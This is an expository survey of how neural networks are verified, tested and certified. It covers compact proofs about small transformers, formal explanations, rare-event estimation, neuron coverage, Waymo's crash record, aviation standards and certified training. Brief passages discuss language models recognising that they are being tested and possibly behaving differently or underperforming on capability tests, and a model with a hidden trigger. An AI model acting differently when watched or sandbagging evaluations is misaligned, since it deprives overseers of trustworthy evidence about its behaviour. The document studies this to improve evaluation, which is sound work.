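The network gives each number an attention weight that depends almost entirely on the number's size, and it copies the numbers to the output in proportion to these weights. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the input 10, 21, 20, 5, the number 21 therefore gets about 77% of the attention and 20 gets about 23%, so the network answers 21. The last number also has a weak influence on the output that bypasses attention.

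The first shortcut uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. If the network is right on every input containing only the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number from the sequence, it is also right when the other numbers are mixed. The proof then only has to cover combinations of three numbers, at most 64^3 or about 262,000, with a few variants of each. The order of the numbers hardly affects the network's output, so the proof assumes the worst order each time. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

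Shorter proofs have to avoid even these combinations by bounding parts of the network separately and assuming the worst case for each. Like interval bounds, the result can be much looser than necessary when the parts depend on the same inputs. If one part adds a number between 0 and 63 to a score and another subtracts the same number, they always cancel, but their separate worst cases lower the score by 63. Gross and colleagues tightened the bound by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst cases.

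They tried 102 strategies, namely brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of a still shorter proof. These are typical results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force: run every input | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic: combinations of three numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic: worst case of each part, with averages moved | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
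| The same without moving averages | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Attention and direct influence both reduced to a few directions | 2^21 | 28.3% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the bound it proves is less than five percentage points lower. With even less computation, the guarantee falls quickly. Its strength also depends on how well the explanation fits the network. Some of the proofs replace the table of attention scores with a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. Proofs of the same length gave higher bounds for networks whose scores were closer to this pattern.

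The case for the method is strongest with longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2^148 operations, or about 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. Still, a programmer could solve the task in a line of code, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs taught them nothing fundamentally new about the networks.

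### How small errors spoil the bound

No explanation fits a trained network exactly, so a proof has to account for what the explanation leaves out. In these networks, the table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues subtracted the patterns they understood from each matrix and examined what was left. In one network, any two scores in the same row of the remaining table differed by at most 1.85, which was small enough to be harmless.

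However, they had to multiply the four matrices to establish this figure, which takes more computation than the shortest proofs allow. A method that needs less computation measures how much each matrix can stretch a list of numbers on its own. The results were about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Multiplying them gives about 30, which allows a difference of up to 43 between two scores. A measure of each matrix's size that takes even less computation allows a difference of up to 2,732. Both limits are correct, but they assume that each matrix stretches exactly the errors that the one before it stretched most, which doesn't happen in the real network.

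With more work, the team lowered the limit to 5.67 in one kind of proof, which guaranteed about two-thirds accuracy. Another kind, which needs fewer operations, gave a limit of 97 and guaranteed about one-third accuracy.

Additional layers make this worse. If the error after one layer is at most ε, and the next layer can stretch errors by a factor of up to K and adds a new error of up to δ, the limit becomes

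Kε + δ.

With K = 2 and δ = 0.01, the limit on the error after ten layers is about 10, a thousand times the error each layer adds. Errors in a trained network may mostly cancel out, but a proof can use this only if somebody explains why. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation.

### Later compact proofs

The next step was to include MLP blocks. The best-known explanation of a network that adds numbers on a clock had left open how its neurons combine the sines and cosines. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, answered this for networks that add modulo 59 by a related method. Each neuron contributes something like one thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate the area

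∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle. The area is greatest when c is the right answer. How far a sum of rectangles can be from the true area depends on their widths, which one can read from the weights. Yip and colleagues could therefore limit the block's error without running it on every pair of numbers, in time proportional to the number of weights.

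Proofs can also help decide between rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. Two earlier teams had published different explanations of such networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound on accuracy from either, but using their own explanation, which combines elements of both, they proved that 45 of 100 networks were at least 95% accurate. Their verification program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly, uses its symmetry to check it in a single run, and calculates a bound on how far the real network can differ from it. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force.

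The guarantee was zero for roughly half of the networks, and the team found that many of these did not follow the explanation. Experiments that intervene on a network's activity were less able to tell correct explanations from incorrect ones, and seemed to support one of the earlier explanations even on a network where it could not be true. However, a guarantee of zero doesn't refute an explanation, because the person who turned the explanation into a proof may have assumed worse errors than necessary.

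In all these studies, people wrote a new proof strategy for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) instead describes a general recipe that starts from a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with one shared list of features. The recipe follows the features from layer to layer and adds up the errors with the formula above. The test model has 33 million weights and writes simple children's stories. The bound was too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model, but it gave a meaningful limit for a single MLP block.

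Much of the error arises when several features act on the same neuron, because their joint effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. The team therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty on these interactions. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, the new crosscoders retained 63% of the block's performance, compared with 10% for ordinary ones. This makes proofs easier, but the study doesn't report a useful guarantee for the full model.

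### Guarantees for one circuit or one decision

A proof about part of a network, or about a single answer, is more manageable. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a neural network verifier to check circuits. The method joins the full network and a copy reduced to the circuit into one larger network, as CAISAR does to compare networks. The verifier then proves that the two outputs differ by no more than a set amount for every input in a region around the chosen examples. Earlier methods compare the two only on samples, and Hadad and colleagues found that tiny changes to the input could make circuits identified this way disagree with the full network.

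They also showed that the claim that a circuit contains nothing superfluous can mean several things. Take a network with six parts that processes two bits, x₁ and x₂. Its output is 1 if an odd number of parts equal 1. The parts compute

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂, 0,

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. Pairs of equal parts cancel, so the network always returns x₂. The first three parts form a correct circuit, and removing any one of them breaks it. But removing the second and third together leaves the first part, which is correct on its own. A search that tests one part at a time would stop too early. Stronger guarantees need more calls to the verifier, and each call can be slow.

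Hadad and colleagues tested their method on image networks that are standard in verification research, but proofs about language models are harder. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) re-examined a well-known claim that two attention heads (separate attention operations within a layer) in GPT-2's first layer detect repeated words. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, one head attended to the earlier occurrence every time and the other did so 36 times. An attempt to prove that both heads would keep doing so under very small changes to the input succeeded for 1 of the 60 sentences. Such small changes rarely correspond to changing a word, so the result does not contradict the original claim, but it does show how little of the claim a proof currently covers.

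A sufficient explanation of a single decision is a set of input features that is enough to determine it. If these features keep their values, the network's answer stays the same however the others vary within a permitted range. The explanation is minimal if no feature can be left out.

Suppose a network approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and either no debts or a guarantor. For an applicant with all three, "high income and no debts" is a minimal sufficient explanation, and so is "high income and a guarantor". *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes the usual algorithm, which starts with all the features and tries to drop them one by one. Each time, a verifier checks whether the remaining features still guarantee the decision, and if they don't, the algorithm puts the dropped feature back. Which explanation it finds depends on the order in which it tries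 the features. The explanation comes with a proof that it holds for the actual network, unlike the saliency maps that hardly changed when researchers scrambled the weights.

The algorithm is slow because it needs one check per feature, and every check is an NP-complete problem. A 32-by-32-pixel photograph needs 1,024 checks, which at 100 seconds each would take more than a day. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) named this as a main obstacle and proposed faster searches and explanations made of bundles of features. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) first merges neurons that behave alike, producing a smaller network that returns a range that always contains the original's output. Features that are sufficient for the smaller network are therefore also sufficient for the original.

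*FAME* (2026) reports the first formal explanations of this approximate kind for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 photographs. Exact methods are too slow for this network, so *FAME* also measures how much larger its explanations might be than minimal ones. Even a minimal explanation shows only which pixels were enough to determine the network's output, not how the network used them.

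### Estimates that assume independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the first work on compact proofs, has instead pursued a method that gives up the certainty of proof. It described its research as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are independent until someone points out a connection between them. Unlike the conclusion of a valid proof, the estimate can change when someone offers a new argument.

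One measure of a matrix's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. By this measure, the remaining table has a size of about 12, but the worst-case rule, which multiplies the sizes of the four attention matrices, guarantees only that it is at most 1,932. If the matrices were independent and random, the typical size would be about 10.7 (1,932 divided by 32^1.5, because each of the three multiplications sums over 32 numbers). This estimate is much closer to the true size, but it is slightly too low, so it would be false as a guaranteed upper bound.

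ARC cares most about rare and catastrophic behaviour. *competing with sampling*, a summary of one of ARC's posts, describes a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10^-18, and random testing needs about 10^18 tests to find it. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million tests per condition. If an analyst then finds that the second condition holds whenever the first does, the estimate for the catastrophe rises to 10^-12. Estimating the conditions separately therefore works only if the analyst has found every important connection between them.

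Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such estimates on transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random text and chose words that the model would predict next with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion texts. They allowed each method only about 65,000 runs, too few for most of these words to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

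One group of methods, importance sampling, draws texts from a distribution altered to make the word more likely, then weights each text to correct for the change. A text made 1,000 times as likely counts one thousandth as much. The method closest to ARC's ideas splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, which turns 65,000 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

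Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find texts that produce the word, and this isn't always feasible. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers. A model with a well-hidden trigger could pose the same difficulty. The experiments involved only single words and texts whose words were chosen independently, a much simpler case than an AI agent carrying out a harmful plan.

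*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) later found fault with the independence assumption, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other and language models have some extremely large activations. In practice, the assumption mostly made estimates too high. The paper's own method approaches the rare event in stages and multiplies their probabilities. For example, five stages with a 1 in 100 chance each give a probability of 1 in 10 billion. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) deals with a different source of rare failures, the random choices a model makes when it answers the same prompt many times.

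ARC moved to simpler networks and a more general theory. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton presented the theory's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, which holds that analysing a computation can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports an algorithm that does this for the average output of MLPs with random weights. It works through the network layer by layer, as bound propagation does, but carries forward averages, variances and similar statistics instead of worst-case limits. For typical random weights, it reaches a given precision with less computation than sampling. ARC has launched a public contest to improve such algorithms.

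Training a network creates the kind of connections that the independence assumption ignores. ARC hopes to record these connections as they form during training, because it could in principle be impossible to find them efficiently in a finished network. But ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find such structure and use it in an estimate. In *returning to arc*, ARC's executive director thinks that good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the networks. The director puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks that a failure could become clear within 6 to 12 months.

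## Testing, operating records and certification

Nearly all software and neural networks in use have no proof of any kind. People trust them because they passed tests and have worked so far. The same arithmetic limits how much such evidence can show about a program or a network.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

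(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials. The target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and that each aircraft has many critical systems.

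Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, came to the same conclusion at NASA, also in 1993. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which would run for ten billion hours on average before it failed. Seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000, and budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

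Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli re-examined, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and it would take about 340,000 years of testing to encounter the last one. Testing is more practical for a system that handles few inputs. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would be only 1.3 years. But flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. Testing also requires someone or something to judge whether each answer is right.

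Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of at least t more is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. To expect much more, the observer needs a good reason to trust the program before the test starts. A successful development method is only a weak reason. If all ten earlier products of a method met their targets, the same reasoning gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993, 16 years before Klein's team finished the seL4 proof, they knew of no such problems.

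In a 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers are correct. They also complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. The study of CompCert by Yang's team and the study of three distributed systems by Fonseca's team are among the few sources of such evidence.

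The 3/n rule assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system does not change. Strictly, every update restarts the count, because a fix can introduce a new fault. An engineer who has changed one line of a program can often argue that the rest behaves as before. Retraining a network may change every weight, so there is less reason to carry over its old record.

### Coverage of code and of neurons

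Since engineers cannot run enough random tests, they choose tests that exercise as much of the program as possible. Statement coverage is the share of statements that ran at least once. Decision coverage counts how many of the yes-or-no decisions came out both ways. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests in which each condition within a decision changes the outcome on its own. A simplified rule for an aircraft's thrust reversers might read:

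```
deploy = on_ground and (lever_pulled or maintenance_mode)
```

Its three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests achieve MC/DC:

| On ground | Lever pulled | Maintenance mode | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, and the outcome changes. The first and third differ only in the lever, and the last two only in maintenance mode, and the outcome changes in both cases. Measuring coverage reveals statements that no test has run, but full coverage does not show that a program is right, since a statement can work on one input and fail on another.

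These measures provide almost no information about how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because the same code runs for every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input covered 100% of the code for most of the networks they tested. They proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. The same input covered less than 10% of the neurons.

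DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task, such as steering a car, and alters a picture until they disagree and previously inactive neurons become active. If one network turns left and the others turn right, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the picture. Csmith used the same idea to test compilers. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks, about one a second on average, on a laptop. One steering network correctly turned left on a road picture, but when the picture was slightly darker it steered right, into the guard rail.

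The errors were real, but coverage may have had little to do with finding them. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that they were probably found because of the search for inputs that fool the network. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this by generating 2,095 sets of test pictures for eight networks while deliberately raising neuron coverage. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive link between coverage and the number of successful attacks on the network, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the pictures less natural. The team added that researchers have similar doubts about how well code coverage predicts the discovery of bugs, so part of this weakness comes from the software measure on which neuron coverage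 is based.

Later measures were designed to describe the neurons' activity more fully. NLC, one of the most prominent, measures how widely activations vary, separately and together. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set includes all the tests in the smaller one. NLC's developers had dealt with this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.

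*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that, for language models, inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise. The coverage measures mostly responded to an input being new. They were better at distinguishing varied test sets, succeeding in 26 to 30 of 33 settings, depending on the kind of variety. Testers can therefore use them to detect a test set that lacks variety, but a high score is no reason to expect few remaining faults.

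A statement in a program has a particular job, and one test can show whether it does that job at all. But no requirement specifies what a neuron should do, and a neuron that has been active once may still contribute to errors in combination with thousands of others.

### Waymo's record

An operating record can provide evidence of safety without a proof, as it does for Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo reports that they drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five American metropolitan areas. By its own analysis, they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 82% fewer, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

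These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. That difference is too large to be due to chance. If crash counts vary randomly in the usual way, the true reduction is between roughly 79% and 85%. This range doesn't account for any error in the human benchmark, which is harder to judge.

An independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Robotaxi companies have to report minor bumps that a human driver wouldn't report to the police, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and counted only the 22% they judged serious enough. Waymo's crash rate is based on 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles (Carrier Management,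 2026). With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

The results also varied widely around the average, by city and by type of crash. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the rate was slightly higher than human drivers', based on a small sample. *Rise of the machines*, the study itself, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. It also warns that reading crash descriptions one by one will become unworkable as fleets grow.

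Even Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to measure the rates of rare events precisely. If something has never happened in that distance, the 3/n rule shows only that it happens less than once in about 90 million miles. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, that limit is once in 4.5 million hours, more than 200 times as often as aviation permits for a catastrophic failure. American drivers cause roughly one death per 80 million miles, so they would have caused only three or four deaths over the same distance. Comparisons of deaths are therefore much less certain than comparisons of injuries.

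A record also covers only the conditions in which the cars drove. The human benchmarks on Waymo's website are for surface streets, not freeways. In 2026 Waymo suspended its driverless freeway rides and recalled cars.

The evidence from city streets is still useful despite the suspension and the recalls. But counting miles has another weakness, because every car in the fleet runs much the same software. One unfamiliar situation can lead several cars into the same mistake on the same day, whereas human drivers make mistakes more independently. A proof that the cars never enter a closed road would be stronger evidence, but someone would first have to define a closed road in terms of what the sensors record.

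### Models that recognise a test

Test results predict how a system will behave in use only if it behaves the same way when tested. Ordinary programs usually do, because they have no information about whether they are being tested. A well-known exception is the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, exposed in 2015, which detected official emissions tests and reduced the cars' emissions during them. Engineers had written that code on purpose, and investigators could find it by examining the program.

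Some language models now output text suggesting that they may be in a test, although no one programmed them to. This makes it harder to predict from test results how the models will behave in use.

A model that mentions a possible test may still behave as it would otherwise, so the mention does not show that the results are wrong. But it weakens the statistical evidence. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, identifies 90% of them as possible tests, and might behave differently when it does not. Only the other 300 tests are then evidence of how it behaves in that case, and the upper limit on its failure rate there rises from 0.1% to 1%. Adding more tests of the same kind lowers this limit only slowly. Testers can make tests more realistic, or use interpretability tools to look for signs that the model has identified a possible test without mentioning it, although such tools have had mixed results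 in experiments with known answers.

### What aviation standards ask of software

Certifiers do not wait three billion hours before approving software. The standard for airborne software, DO-178C, sets no failure rate for software. It assigns each program a level from A to E according to how severe the effects of its failure could be, with A for catastrophic failures, and requires more evidence at higher levels. Level A has 71 objectives, compared with 26 for level D.

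Many of them concern traceability. Engineers break system requirements down into software requirements, and then into requirements detailed enough to code from. Reviewers must be able to trace every requirement to the code and tests for it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Engineers must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement.

Engineers derive the tests from the requirements and use coverage to check the tests. Level C requires statement coverage, level B adds decision coverage, and level A adds MC/DC. If the tests miss part of the code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Coverage is useful here because the program's structure should match its requirements, whereas the neurons in a neural network are not expected to.

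DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants replace some reviews and tests with formal proof. Applicants must use a notation with an exact meaning, show that the method is sound, and justify every assumption. Where proof replaces testing, they must show by other means that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing unintended. They must still run some tests on the actual computer. Tools such as Astrée, which Airbus applied to flight-control software, fit this scheme well.

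| Demand | Conventional program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed requirements | Engineers write them before the code | For tasks such as vision, a dataset largely replaces them |
| Every part traceable to a requirement | Reviewers follow links from lines of code | Nobody chose a weight to meet a particular requirement |
| Structural coverage | Gaps reveal missing tests or unneeded code | One input can run all the code |
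| Credit for formal proof | Available for properties that matter to the aircraft | Sound tools exist, but mostly prove local robustness |

The ordinary code that multiplies the weights and inputs can meet all these demands, but it would still be correct with weights that made the aircraft crash. The collision-avoidance networks that researchers use to compare verifiers come closer to meeting the demands because they have only a few named inputs.

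The standard's logic has critics. Littlewood and Strigini summarized the position of its predecessor, DO-178B, roughly as follows: the aircraft needs a very low failure probability, nobody can demonstrate one, so certifiers will accept something else that is not sufficient. They acknowledged that some people called this summary a caricature. In 2011 they still found little hard evidence that the recommended practices produce the required reliability. They also noted with some irritation that defenders of the standard cited their work to argue that nobody should demand what cannot be shown.

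Standards outside aviation give statistics a larger role. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level. The standard also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, asks whether the software always has to be so reliable. If another part of the system, such as a simple controller that takes over, can catch a failure, the main program can be less reliable than the system as a whole.

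Littlewood and Strigini later suggested treating good practice as evidence that a program may have no faults at all, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate. This helps explain why aviation's methods do not carry over to image classifiers. It is reasonable to think that a small, carefully reviewed flight program is probably free of faults, but a classifier that gets 1% of its test pictures wrong clearly is not, so its developers have to argue about how often it fails and what happens when it does.

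### Standards for learned components

The new standards for machine learning shift much of the evidence from the code to the data and the training process. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its guidance in March 2024, covering systems that assist a person or work in a team with one, but not more advanced automation. Under EASA's approach, called learning assurance, an applicant defines the conditions in which the network will operate, shows that the data represent them, keeps training and test data apart, and estimates how well the network will perform on new data. The applicant must verify the trained model again after converting it for the aircraft's computer. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on draft specifications for trustworthy AI, a step towards turning the guidance into rules.

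SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been working on a joint industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019, and it was still a draft in late 2025. Its first version covers only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards. It excludes systems that keep learning in flight, whose test records would not stay valid.

For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a provisional document that ISO later revises, turns into a full standard or withdraws. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on two existing standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 deals with harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. When a network misses a pedestrian, ISO 21448 is usually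 the relevant standard, since no component or line of code has failed. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 have to derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data with the same care as its design, and monitor it in use. They then have to present an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Under all of these documents, developers can show measured performance within stated conditions, supported by records of how they achieved it, instead of proving that a network gives the right answer. The description of those conditions is therefore critical, and for street scenes it is as hard to write as the specification it replaces.

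### Safety cases for frontier AI

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It links claims to evidence so that a critic can challenge each step. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. Bloomfield and colleagues, in their work on autonomous vehicles, want a safety case to show how much trust the vehicle needs, whether it deserves that trust at first use, and whether it will still deserve it as roads, threats and software change.

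Traditional safety cases are poorly suited to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain that a conventional case starts from a precise specification and a list of known hazards, and breaks a claim about the whole system into claims about its parts. Developers of frontier models discover what a model can do only after training it. There is often no correct answer to test against, and when a company builds on someone else's model, the supplier may update it after the safety review.

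Lee and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence that a case can combine, including formal methods, test results, field data, expert judgement, comparison with an existing system, and evidence about the model's internal mechanisms. Instead of "the system meets its specification", a case may support the weaker claim that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, or that a measured risk stays below an agreed threshold. Lee and colleagues point out that a comparison provides little evidence of safety if nobody ever established that the existing system was safe.

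Another common form is the inability argument, which holds that a model is not capable of a certain harm. For cyberattacks, it might run as follows:

1. A serious attack of this kind requires certain skills.
2. A set of test tasks represents those skills.
3. Skilled testers tried to get the best performance out of the model, and it still failed the tasks.
4. The model therefore cannot carry out the attack or give much help with it.

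This argument does not rely on a theorem about the model. It fails if the tasks leave out a route to the same harm, if better prompts or tools would have raised the model's performance, or if the model underperformed because it recognised the test. It also stops holding as models improve, and developers then have to rely on safeguards and monitoring.

Writing a safety case used to be good evidence that its authors understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, think this is no longer certain, because developers are under pressure to move fast and AI can write coherent-looking documents that nobody understands. They propose that whoever approves a system should write a separate statement of what they do and do not understand. Others would check the statement by asking that person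 to explain the argument, predict the system's behaviour and challenge weak steps.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write safety-critical code. A safety case for the model would have helped the company build its own, but frontier developers do not currently supply these to customers. The researchers drafted questions for the decision-maker but have not yet tried them on one.

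## Networks designed to be checked

Until AI systems began to write proofs, nearly all verified programs came from people who had designed them to be proved correct, as Klein's team did with seL4. Researchers have also tried designing neural networks to be easier to check, and each time they gave up something in return, usually accuracy or computing time.

### Bounds in the loss function

Ordinary training optimizes a network only for right answers on the training pictures. It does not keep a verifier's bounds tight, so the bounds on the finished network are often too loose to prove anything. Certified training makes the bounds part of the loss, the number that training is designed to reduce.

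For a classifier with two classes, let m be the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one. The usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is small when m is large and positive. Suppose m is 3 for one picture. If each pixel may change slightly, an adversarial attack (a search for a harmful change) finds a version with m = 1, while interval bound propagation guarantees only that m never falls below −1.

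| Margin used in the loss | m | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 3 | 0.05 |
| Worst picture the attack found | 1 | 0.31 |
| Lower limit from interval bounds | −1 | 1.31 |

The true worst-case loss lies somewhere between 0.31 and 1.31. Training on the attack alone produces networks that resist attacks but are very hard to prove robust. Training on the interval bounds alone produces networks that are easy to prove robust but less accurate. Recent methods mix the two:

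loss = (1 − α) · (attack loss) + α · (bound loss).

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, a method that uses such a mixture. AD-CERT first trains a teacher network on attacked pictures. A second network of the same design then learns to give an attacked picture the probabilities that the teacher gives the original, while the bound loss keeps the second network's intervals tight. After training, the verifier α,β-CROWN counts the pictures for which it can prove the second network robust.

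Crude interval bounds work better in the training loss than the tighter linear bounds that verifiers use. Melis and colleagues cite one possible explanation, which is that tighter bounds make the loss jump as the weights change, making it harder to reduce.

These are results on CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column counts pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier finds a proof.

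| Method | Change allowed per colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only (the teacher) | 2/255 | 88.7% | about 0 |
| Interval bounds only | 2/255 | 67.5% | 56.0% |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| Attacks only (the teacher) | 8/255 | 73.6% | about 0 |
| Interval bounds only | 8/255 | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% |

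The zeros for the teachers are estimates from ten pictures, for each of which the verifier found no proof within 1,000 seconds. They don't mean that the teachers are fragile. A strong set of attacks failed on 72.4% of the pictures with the teacher for 2/255, and on 68.4% with the AD-CERT network. Certified training therefore produced robustness that a verifier can prove, but it lowered accuracy by more than nine percentage points and slightly reduced robustness as far as attacks can measure it.

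SortNet's design guarantees that no score can change by more than the largest change to any input value. So if the right class leads by more than twice the permitted change, no permitted change can alter the answer. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods of this kind the unquestioned leaders on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 56.9%, much lower than AD-CERT's.

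Classifiers trained without regard to robustness label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. On TinyImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes, AD-CERT's ordinary accuracy was 40.1% and its certified accuracy 28.2%, even though each colour value could change by only one brightness level. The method can make robustness much easier to prove, but the networks it produces are still too inaccurate for most uses, and the proofs still cover only local robustness.

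### Transformers with few connections

Certified training doesn't make a network easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make small language models easier to read by training them with almost all weights set to zero. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections and it is harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

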